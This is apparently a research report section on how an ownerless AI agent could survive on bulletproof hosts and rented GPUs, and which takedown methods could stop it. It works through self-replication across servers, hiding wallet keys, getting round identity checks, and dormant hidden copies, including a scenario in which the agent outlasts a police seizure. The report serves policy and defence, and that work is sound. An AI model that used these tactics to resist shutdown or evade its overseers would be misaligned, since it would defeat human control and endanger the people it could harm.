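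However, the host would weigh only the risk that the agent adds, and hosts that serve ransomware groups already face plenty. In June 2026 the FBI announced Operation Riptide, a 60-day campaign against cybercriminals and the services they rely on, including hosting. In July the European Union added its own sanctions on Volosovik and two of his companies. A quiet agent that sells translations might add no measurable risk for such a host. It might even be one of the safer customers, because it has no victims to complain.

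The agent's behaviour could change, though, and the host would have nobody to hold responsible. A host that wants to stay on good terms with its local police, as RBN reportedly did, can warn a human customer to leave local companies alone. A customer who lives in the same country has his own reasons to comply. An ownerless agent can follow the same rule, but it can't lose its home or go to prison for breaking it. If it attacked a Russian bank, the host would be the only person the Russian police could arrest.

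A capable agent could also be a danger to the host. Its server may share a machine or network with those of other criminals, whose stolen data and wallets would be attractive targets if the agent could break in. The agent's memory files may also contain a complete record of its dealings with the host, which police could read after a seizure.

A host can also charge a risky tenant more instead of refusing it, as Virtualine did with its protection plan and MaxiDed did with its "abuse fee". A host that discovered its tenant was an AI agent with no owner would probably raise the price before it gave up the income.

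### What the host could do to the agent

Whoever controls a machine can usually copy what is on it. On a virtual server, the host can save the contents of memory while the customer's programs run, and the customer may not notice. On a dedicated server, the host can restart the machine from another disk and read any drive that isn't encrypted. The host would find the agent's weights, instructions and wallet keys.

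A copy of the agent's weights is worth nothing if anyone can download the model. But if the agent runs a stolen copy of a leading company's unreleased model, the weights could be worth far more than all the rent the host will ever collect, and the host could sell them or run copies itself.

The agent's wallet is the simpler thing to steal. In the example above, stealing $5,000 would earn the host as much as renting out the server for more than eight years. Hosts have the same opportunity to rob their human customers, but presumably hold back to protect their reputation and avoid revenge. Yalishanda's ban shows that a single complaint can damage even one of the oldest hosts. An agent could also complain on a forum, if it had an account that other members trusted and was still running after the theft. A host that expected neither a complaint nor revenge would have little reason not to steal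 the money.

The host could also inform on the agent. The $10 million reward in the Media Land case suggests that a government that badly wanted to find a particular agent might pay a great deal. Betraying an agent might not frighten the host's other customers the way betraying a human would, because they could tell themselves that the agent was never one of them. A host facing criminal charges would have an even stronger motive, because it could offer the agent's location in return for leniency.

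Ordinary disk encryption gives an agent only limited protection. It keeps the files secret while the machine is off, but the weights and keys have to be readable while the model runs, and the host can then copy them from memory. After a power cut, a person can type the password from home, but an agent that exists only on that machine can't, because it isn't running yet. Either the password is stored on the machine, where the host can find it, or another copy of the agent has to supply it from elsewhere.

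Protected hardware, often called confidential computing, closes part of this gap. The processor encrypts the memory with a key the host doesn't have and produces a signed statement of which software is running. Another computer can check that statement before sending the password. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes some agents that run inside this kind of hardware. A host with only remote access to such a machine couldn't read the agent's keys by the methods described above.

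A host that can open the machine's case has more ways to steal from the agent. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment placed between the processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, including keys that let them forge the signed statement. The manufacturers generally don't promise protection against somebody with physical access. A monolithic host has that access, while an agile host renting machines in other companies' data centres usually doesn't. The agent would therefore be safer from theft with an agile host, but the legitimate provider that the host rents from can remove the agent after a complaint.

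No hardware stops a host from turning off the machine a tenant rents. The host can threaten to do this unless the agent pays more, without reading any of the agent's files. It would have to make the threat before turning the machine off, because an agent whose only copy was on that machine couldn't pay afterward.

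## What an AI model needs and what bulletproof hosts sell

A bulletproof host can rent to an AI agent only the machines it owns or can get from other providers. Nearly all documented offers are for ordinary servers, which are enough for a phishing page or a command server. The hardware usually used to run the best downloadable AI model would cost hundreds of times as much to rent as an ordinary server.

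### What the hosts offer

The newer services that Intel 471 examined in August 2026 sell virtual servers, domain names, encryption certificates and relays that hide a website's real address. TrendAI's overview of the underground market also lists dedicated servers, private network connections and protection against traffic floods. Neither source mentions graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that usually run large models. There seems to be no documented offer of GPU servers in 2026 from a host that researchers have identified as bulletproof.

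Some underground shops let buyers choose servers by their hardware, according to TrendAI, so a few machines with GPUs could still easily be in a catalogue that no researcher has described. One offshore host that advertises privacy has offered servers for GPU computation and cryptocurrency mining, although its virtual servers were in greater demand. Nothing suggests that this host ignores abuse complaints, so it doesn't count as bulletproof here.

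An agile host doesn't need to own GPUs. If one of its suppliers rents out GPU servers, the host could offer them as soon as a customer asks. The most likely reason for the gap is that few customers have asked for GPUs, since a command server doesn't need one.

### How large current models are

An agent that runs its own model needs one whose weights it can copy. Unless somebody has stolen a company's private model, it needs an open-weight model, which the developer has published for download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published that model's weights in November 2026.

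Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December this model was 93 days behind the best public closed models. It scored 337 on a combined index of test results, compared with 368 for the leading closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the lag behind the strongest existing models is probably longer.

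The gap also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete and estimated the gap at about four and a half months. By any of these measures, an ownerless agent could run a model that would have been among the world's best earlier in the same year.

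The difficulty is the size of the file. A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights, and the file takes up roughly

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}.$$

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per parameter. They can then round each parameter to about 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but somewhat reduces the model's quality. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the two should be the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives that size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at exactly 4 bits each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026).

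K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). It has 896 groups of parameters, called experts, and uses 16 at a time. But those 16 change from token to token, so the whole file has to stay in memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed.

The table compares K3 with smaller models. Data-centre GPUs commonly have 80 GB of memory. The copying times are for a connection that runs at full speed throughout.

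| Model | Parameters | File size | 80 GB cards, at least | Copying at 1 gigabit a second | Copying at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, about 4 bits | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 20 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| Amazon Ergo, if rounded to 4 bits | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 7 | 1.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Qwen3-Coder (2025), 16 bits | 480 billion | 964 GB | 13 | 2.1 hours | 21 hours |
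| Qwen3-Coder, 4 bits | 480 billion | 240 GB | 4 | 32 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (2024), 4 bits | 32 billion | 20 GB | 1 | Under 3 minutes | 27 minutes |

The 4-bit version of Qwen3-Coder would exactly fill three cards, but it needs a fourth because a model also uses memory to keep track of the text it is working on, and longer text takes more. The other rows also leave some room for this, though not always enough for long documents.

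Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs or similar chips for running K3 in production, according to Yotta Labs, but that advice is for companies that serve many users at once. A single agent could manage with fewer, and one expensive machine could be enough. A machine with eight of the largest current cards, which have 288 GB each, would hold the file with about 700 GB to spare. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, says K3 needs several machines linked together, which is true with 80 GB cards, since they usually come eight to a machine.

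The connection may be slow, since one ordinary GPU-server company caps some of its plans at 100 megabits a second. At that speed, an agent that ran K3 and lost its server would need a day and a half to copy the model to a new one. It wouldn't need to recover the weights from the old server, because the new one could download the same public file. The agent could lose only its memory, instructions and wallet keys, which are small enough to back up in seconds.

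### What the hardware costs

GPU rental prices vary a great deal between sellers. Suppose an 80 GB card costs $2.50 an hour, or about $1,825 a month:

| Setup | Cards | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder at 4 bits | 4 | $7,300 |
| Kimi K3 on three machines | 24 | $43,800 |
| Kimi K3 as Moonshot recommends | 64 | $116,800 |

MaxiDed's median price for a dedicated server with abuse allowed was $146 a month. Even at $1 an hour per card, the four-card setup would still cost $2,920 a month, 20 times as much.

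The risk of losing a GPU server early would add little to the cost of renting it. On MaxiDed's riskiest packages, 19 percent of leases ended early, with six days lost on each. At that rate, the expected loss on a one-month lease of four cards is about $270, less than 4 percent of the rent, so an agent that could afford the rent could also cover the loss. A reseller that had paid the provider in advance might be less willing to accept the risk, and would probably want the agent to pay first.

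A large model can also run without GPUs, but much more slowly. One budget host has advertised a dedicated server with 256 GB of ordinary memory, just enough for the 4-bit version of Qwen3-Coder, for $120 a month. The model uses 35 billion parameters to generate each token, so the server has to read about 17.5 GB from memory per token. Its two processors can read at most about 154 GB a second, which limits the model to fewer than nine tokens a second. The real speed might be three tokens a second, in which case a 2,000-token plan would take 11 minutes to write.

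That is too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for an agent with no deadline. The servers that bulletproof hosts already sell could therefore run a fairly large model if they had enough memory, though the agent would also earn money slowly. Almost no rented server could run K3 this way, because it needs more than 1.5 terabytes of memory.

### A small server with the model elsewhere

An agent that buys inference needs only a cheap virtual server to store its memory and run the program that carries out its actions. Even a slow connection can handle the text it exchanges with the model.

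People already use servers in this way on a large scale. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes relays that pass requests to leading American models for people in regions where the companies don't offer them. Despite the headline, the article's summary counts only a little more than 10,800 such servers. Even the lower number shows that model companies have trouble telling who is behind a request. The relays' operators presumably open new accounts when the companies close old ones, which an ownerless agent would have to do itself.

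The weak point is the account, because a company that sells access to its own closed model can end that access everywhere at once.

Open-weight models make this less decisive, because several companies can sell access to the same model. Thunder Compute considers buying such access the only option for most teams that want to use K3. An agent that lost its account with one seller could switch to another and keep using the same model. To stop it, investigators would need every seller to recognise it, much as they need every upstream provider to disconnect a host.

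Sellers of model output can see more than hosting companies, which normally see only that a server is running. The text of every request passes through the seller's machines, so the seller could notice that an agent keeps referring to its own server bills and never to a person. Relays that mix many users' requests would make this pattern harder to spot, and a seller that promises not to keep its customers' text may not look for it.

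### Small models

An agent can run its own model most cheaply by choosing a small one. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so these models may be further behind in real work.

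Later figures support this. Neoteric (2026), a blog about running AI on one's own hardware, compared two models from April on a test of fixing real software bugs. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one GPU, solved 77.2 percent of the problems, and the best closed model solved 87.6 percent. A year earlier the gap had been more than 25 points. At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 GB, so it could move between servers in two minutes over a gigabit connection.

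A narrow gap on one test doesn't mean the small model could keep itself running. It would have to find paying work, deal with strangers who try to cheat it, and avoid expensive mistakes for months, whereas a bug-fixing test ends after each problem. A small model that makes one serious mistake a week might score well on the test and still go bankrupt within a month.

Renting a gaming card with 32 GB of memory would cost $365 a month at an assumed 50 cents an hour. Qu and colleagues cite a blog-writing agent that earned $200 in one week. An agent that earned that much every week could pay for one such card, but would fall far short of the rent for four data-centre cards. In April 2026 one budget host offered a server with an older gaming card for $65 a month, but that card has 8 GB of memory and could hold only a very small model.

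If small models keep improving, the lack of GPUs at bulletproof hosts will matter less. In a talk titled *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that in roughly 18 months a model running on a single 32 GB card would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model. Osman is an enthusiast for local AI, but the forecast roughly continues the trend that Epoch AI measured.

### Renting GPUs on the open market

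An agent with money could skip the bulletproof host and rent GPUs from a provider that stocks them. A March 2026 report examines highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which are AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks without supervision. It estimates that the first such system would need tens to hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's 80 GB data-centre cards, and a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters, a range that includes K3.

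At the price assumed above, 50 cards would cost about $91,000 a month. But the report cites research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. If rental prices stayed the same, an equally capable system two years later would cost $10,000 to $23,000 a month.

The large cloud companies check identities, limit what a new account can rent and look for suspicious use. They usually reserve long contracts for companies that pass credit and export checks. Marketplaces that take cryptocurrency require fewer checks, and the March report describes them as one of the easier routes for an agent. However, they have far less computing power to rent out. One claimed to have hundreds of H100s, enough for perhaps a dozen copies of K3, although a single copy can work on many conversations at once. An agent could buy its own GPUs, but somebody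 would have to install them. It might steal computing power instead, but the owners can cut it off once they notice the unexplained use.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, is the best-known test of whether models can get past the checks. It measured the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines. The models of the time could rent servers through cloud companies' software, but they failed the identity checks and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those failures are poor evidence about an agent in late 2026. The March report predicts that later agents will get past the checks with forged documents or help from people.

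More recent work shows that software can avoid identity checks altogether if it rents from the right seller. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a network of servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in bitcoin. A person starts the first server, and from then on the software runs the network using fixed rules, with no AI model. Every twelve hours, the rules determine whether each server extends its lease, rents and sets up a new server, or sends its remaining money to a healthier one before its own lease runs out.

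Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the unmodified program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace that sells virtual servers for bitcoin. Each server cost €98 for 30 days. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the network grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running for 510 days, starting 268 and losing 190 in that time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of $\lambda_{\text{spawn}}$, the rate at which an agent starts new copies. Over those 17 months, each running server started between 0.2 and 0.4 new ones a month. The network also lost between 0.14 and 0.28 servers a month for each one running, even though no one was trying to shut it down. MaxiDed's providers removed the riskiest servers at a rate of about 0.2 a month. If the network had faced that takedown rate as well, it would probably have shrunk, unless the remaining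 servers had earned more.

The experiment also leaves out the cost of running an AI model, which is what makes an agent expensive. An agent could keep its memory on a €98 server and buy a model's output from elsewhere, but it couldn't run K3 on that server. $10,000 would pay for one four-card GPU server for about 41 days. The network also didn't have to find customers, since the researchers supplied its income.

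It also relied on other people's services. Every server came from the same marketplace, which could have refused to renew the leases. Every server checked one public code repository each minute and installed any change it found, so whoever controlled the repository could have rewritten or stopped the whole network. Dogariu and Pouwelse planned to replace this with voting on changes.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining the two technologies, argues that a wallet alone doesn't make an agent autonomous, because an administrator can still turn off its server. But an agent with money and a backup could rent another server, so the administrator's power depends on how many other sellers would accept the agent and how much suitable hardware they have in stock.

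## Which takedown methods would work against an ownerless AI agent

The history of bulletproof hosting suggests a simple argument that nobody could keep an ownerless agent offline:

1. Ordinary hosts would expel the agent.
2. Bulletproof hosts would then take it in.
3. Shutting down a bulletproof host only moves its customers elsewhere.
4. The agent would therefore stay online.

There is no real case of an ownerless AI agent to test these takedown methods against. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other people's systems, but that a full escape is still hypothetical.

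### Testing the premises

Ordinary hosts mostly remove customers who stop paying or attract complaints, so they probably wouldn't remove an agent that sells translations, pays on time and draws no complaints. A host that learned its customer was an ownerless AI agent could end the contract, but it would lose a paying customer that nobody had complained about. Such an agent might stay online for years without needing a bulletproof host.

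A harmful agent would lose its servers at ordinary hosts because its victims would complain, so it would need a host that ignores complaints. Its attacks would also leave IP addresses, payments and login records for investigators to follow, so the agents that most need such a host would also be the easiest to find. Agents that do less harm would be more difficult to stop, such as one that runs a small fraud whose victims seldom notice.

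Bulletproof hosts would probably accept an agent expelled by an ordinary host, if only because they wouldn't know it was an AI. But they might rob it, and researchers haven't documented any that rent out the GPUs a large model needs. The agent might do just as well to open an account with another ordinary host.

The claim that shutdowns only move customers is too strong even for human customers, since nearly half of the booters in the first round of seizures closed for good. Those that came back had owners, who could lose every server and start again a month later. An agent with a single copy can't do that, because nobody is left to restart it. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each forced move, its chance of surviving ten in a row is

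$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Repeated shutdowns that only inconvenience a criminal could permanently stop an agent, unless it keeps copies that investigators can't remove at the same time.

### What each method acts on

Most takedown methods put pressure on the host, so they can still work when the tenant has no owner:

| Method | Acts on | What changes if nobody owns the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The host | The host's warning reaches only the agent |
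| Blocklist | The host, mainly through its other customers | Little; a listing may not affect an agent that sends no email |
| Loss of transit | The host and all its tenants | Little; an agent with its own model keeps running without a connection |
| Seizure | The tenant, and the host if it owns the machine | Police may hold the offender itself as well as its equipment |
| Sanctions | The host and its suppliers | No owner fears the listing, and its legal basis is less certain |
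| Arrest | People at the host | Police have no tenant to arrest |
| Payment controls | The tenant | No owner can pay in cash or use a friend's account |

A host normally forwards a complaint to the customer and asks for an explanation, which would give an ownerless agent time to move. An investigator who suspects such an agent should therefore ask the host not to forward the complaint, and to save the server's memory and connection records before suspending the account. A bulletproof host would probably forward the complaint anyway.

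Cutting off a host's transit immediately stops an agent that buys inference, because its server can no longer reach the model. An agent with its own model could resume work as soon as a new carrier connected the host, so police should seize the server after the disconnection.

Seizure is the takedown method that gains the most from the lack of an owner. A criminal who loses a server can rent another. If police seize an ownerless agent's only server, they have its weights, memory and wallet keys, and nobody is left to restart it. They could also question a copy repeatedly on a machine with no network connection, which *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends for studying rogue AI. The copy might give false answers, so the agent's memory files and payment records would probably be better evidence.

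Arrests have disrupted bulletproof hosts more than any other method. Police could still arrest the operator of a host, who might reveal where the agent is in return for leniency, but they have no such leverage over the agent itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have no effect on a highly capable AI outside human control, because deterrence only works on an adversary that changes its behaviour to avoid punishment.

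An ownerless agent that acts to stay online has a reason to avoid whatever gets it shut down, so the threat of losing its servers might deter it from attacking hospitals, for instance. But the authorities can't threaten it with anything worse than a shutdown, and that threat stops working once the agent expects to lose its servers anyway.

Payment controls can work directly against an agent. An exchange can freeze its account, and a freelance platform can withhold its earnings. But these controls don't affect an agent that keeps bitcoin in its own wallet and pays a host that accepts it. Bitcoin transactions are public, so investigators can still trace those payments, which may lead them to the host.

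### Who may seize the server, and who could object

A host can usually suspend a customer under its contract without going to court. Police generally need a warrant to take the machine, and they need grounds to suspect a crime, but they don't need to know who rented it. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, this is hardest to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated. Prosecutors would have a better case against an operator who had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

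If the owner died before the agent's first break-in, there may be no offender. However, police seldom know at the start of an investigation whether a person is behind an attack, and they may be able to get a warrant if they reasonably suspect that someone is.

Civil law has a similar gap. A technology scholar told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the legal system is meant to redress harms by people and corporations that respond to a court, and that some entities now do not respond to one. California recently barred defendants from avoiding civil liability solely because an AI acted autonomously, but a victim still has to find someone to sue.

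American courts can sometimes hear a case against property itself, as in United States v. 422 Casks of Wine (1828), even if the owner is unknown. A court might use the same procedure to decide who gets an agent's server or the money in its wallet, but moving the money would require the wallet's key.

The agent couldn't contest a seizure because it is not a legal person, but others could. The host or its supplier may own the hardware, other customers may have data on the same machine, and a dead owner's heirs may claim the agent's wallet. If the agent runs a stolen model, the model's developer will want the weights back.

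*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* proposes that an untraceable AI on a cloud server should belong to whoever first gains decrypted access to it and takes custody. Governments or charities could pay a bounty if capturing the AI would otherwise cost more than the AI is worth. The rule's weakness is that it favors the host, which can copy an agent's memory more easily than anyone else. A bulletproof host that seized an agent it was hosting might become the lawful owner, although police would then at least have an owner to hold responsible. Owning one copy also wouldn't give anyone control over the others.

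In November 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the programs didn't count as property, because nobody could own them, change them or stop others from using them.

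That reasoning probably doesn't protect an agent on a rented server, because somebody could own its weights even if nobody does now, and the host can switch it off. But the same law allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, and there may be no such interest in an ownerless agent. The court also left open whether Tornado Cash itself was an entity the Treasury could sanction. A government could avoid these questions by sanctioning the agent's foreign host.

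### One server out of three

Suppose an agent runs three copies of a mid-sized open-weight model on servers A, B and C, which it rents from three companies in different countries. Each server has four GPUs and costs about $7,300 a month. The agent has $20,000 in bitcoin, and each copy regularly checks whether the other two are running. Police seize server A on a Monday morning. The times below are invented:

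| Time | The agent | The investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The copy on A stops | Unplug A and take its disks |
| 9:10 | B and C get no reply from A | Ask A's host for its connection records |
| 9:20 | B moves the money to a wallet whose key was never on A | Could have moved the money first if they had copied A's memory before unplugging it |
| 10:00 | B rents server D from a fourth company | Learn from the records that A was often in contact with B and C |
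| 11:00 | D has downloaded the model and starts working | Write to the hosts of B and C |
| Tuesday | Three copies are running | B's host suspends its server; C's host asks for a court order |
| The following week | C and D are running, and the agent can afford one more server | Obtain the order for C |

The agent replaced its first lost server within two hours. Srizbi's operators needed two weeks to recover after McColo was disconnected, because they first had to regain contact with their infected computers. The agent doesn't need to contact the lost server, A, because servers B and C already have everything A had.

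But some criminals recover faster. Half of the booters that returned after the December 2022 seizures were back within 19 hours, since their operators mainly needed a new domain name. The agent may therefore recover only hours sooner than a well-prepared criminal.

Part of that advantage is that an agent doesn't sleep. McColo went offline at about half past midnight in Moscow, where Spamhaus believed the people who controlled it were. Prepared copies matter more, because without one on B or C, the agent would not have survived the seizure of A.

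The agent's main weaknesses are hardware and money. The two-hour replacement assumes that a company had a four-GPU server ready and didn't ask for identity papers. If the company checked new customers by hand, the replacement could take days. D's rent also reduces the agent's savings to $12,700. Without new income, the agent can replace only one more server, and it still has to pay next month's rent on the others.

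The agent could lose even more if investigators found its keys. If they had copied A's memory while the server was running, they might have emptied the wallet before B could, leaving the agent unable to pay for D. They might also have found passwords for the agent's accounts at other companies.

The police mistake in this scenario was to seize A before they knew about B and C. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping one component and stopping the whole process, and here the police stopped only a component. They could have watched A's connections first and then asked all three hosts to act in the same hour. Even that might not have worked. If each host independently has a 70 percent chance of acting on the day, the chance that all three do is only

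$$0.7^3 \approx 34\%.$$

Waiting would also have given the agent more time to do harm or start further copies.

Even a simultaneous seizure might miss a copy that isn't running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how an agent could hide pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that watches the news and restarts the agent when the authorities relax. The agent would need to plan far ahead and either break into many devices or trick their owners. Gruetzemacher sees dormant copies as a reason to remove the threat completely before lifting emergency measures.

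*The Closing Window* (2026) describes verifying that nobody has made further copies of a model's weights as extremely difficult. With an open-weight model, trying is pointless because the public can download the weights. Investigators would instead have to look for the agent's memory and keys, and keep watching its known wallets and accounts for months after the last server went offline.

### Proposals for customer checks and network disruption

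Checks on people who rent computing power would make replacement servers harder to get. Even large cloud companies mainly check whether a new customer can pay, although business accounts may also need company registration details. The disruption chapter of the March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents proposes stricter checks that would work against advanced agents. The report also suggests that payment companies could let only registered agents open accounts or make large payments.

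*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms such as Upwork could require strong identity checks or proof that the customer is human. Checks on freelance platforms would reduce an agent's income as well as its supply of servers.

An agent could get around the check by paying a person to pass it, continuing to use an account its dead owner had opened, or finding one seller that doesn't check. The March report says decentralised platforms are more likely to evade such rules, but larger ones are likely to comply. Proof-of-humanity checks could also stop people from using AI agents for lawful errands. These are good reasons not to rely on checks alone, but even a check that only delayed each new server by three days would have left the agent in the scenario with a single running copy from Tuesday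 to Thursday.

Once a provider has identified a harmful agent, the March report recommends starting with easy measures, such as suspending its credentials or slowing its GPUs. If there is enough evidence of a major risk, staff could cut the power, cooling or network connection by hand. The report recommends physical switches over shutdown commands, which an agent skilled at hacking might sabotage. For an agent that rents four GPUs, an ordinary suspension would probably be enough.

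The same chapter proposes that internet providers detect and discard traffic typical of such agents. Nobody yet knows what this traffic would look like, and an agent could vary its own. Providers would also see traffic from so many lawful agents that even a detector with a low error rate would probably produce mostly false alarms, as ASwatch would. The report itself warns that an agent could switch to other routes or countries faster than officials could coordinate.

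An agent could also hide its servers behind Tor. The report cites an estimate that investigators who spent about $80,000 a month running part of the Tor network would have a 90 percent chance of finding a particular hidden server within a month. Police could afford that for an important target but not for hundreds of minor ones.

A more speculative proposal is to feed the agent text that makes its model malfunction or reveal information. According to the March report, this probably wouldn't work against an unknown agent, because defenders usually need many attempts to find such text. But if the agent uses an open-weight model and defenders know which one, they can make those attempts on their own copy. Text that works there may work on every copy of the agent that runs that model, an advantage investigators don't have against a gang of criminals.

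Gruetzemacher ranks responses to a hostile AI by severity. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating individual systems. More serious incidents would justify shutting down parts of the network or groups of data centres. Gruetzemacher reserves cutting off electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, for when humanity is about to lose control of its future.

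An agent on three rented servers clearly doesn't justify shutting down national infrastructure. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that spreads beyond one data centre would be unlikely to involve only two or three. The scenario above is an exception, and the hosting cases suggest that it deserves more planning. Responding to it would require officials who can reach several hosts in different countries on the same day. Fast contact with hosts would be most valuable in the short window Gruetzemacher identifies, when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable machines.

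### Would tolerant states accept this tenant?

A state that tolerates criminal hosts can still arrest operators who attack local victims, but an ownerless agent has no operator to arrest. Russian authorities have acted against hosts when they could charge a domestic offence, so they would probably act against an agent that harmed Russians.

The officials in such a state would first have to believe that the agent had no owner. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run for RAND, a US research organisation, in which officials and analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players didn't know who was behind it.

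In the exercise by Smith and colleagues, participants considered the attack an act of war if China had launched it, but wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. The exercise tested only an American response, but a Chinese or Russian official who received the request for help would also doubt who was responsible, and might suspect that the "rogue agent" was an American operation or an excuse to get access to local servers.

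A quiet agent might survive in such a country simply because officials ignore foreign requests, as Russian police may have done with RBN. A foreign investigator could make officials more likely to act by sending evidence that the agent has local victims or endangers the country's own networks.

A government might also want the agent for itself. Its intelligence service could copy the weights from the host's machine, study them and use the agent, perhaps without telling the country that asked for help. The agent would then have an owner again, and foreign police would be dealing with a state that had a reason to keep it running.
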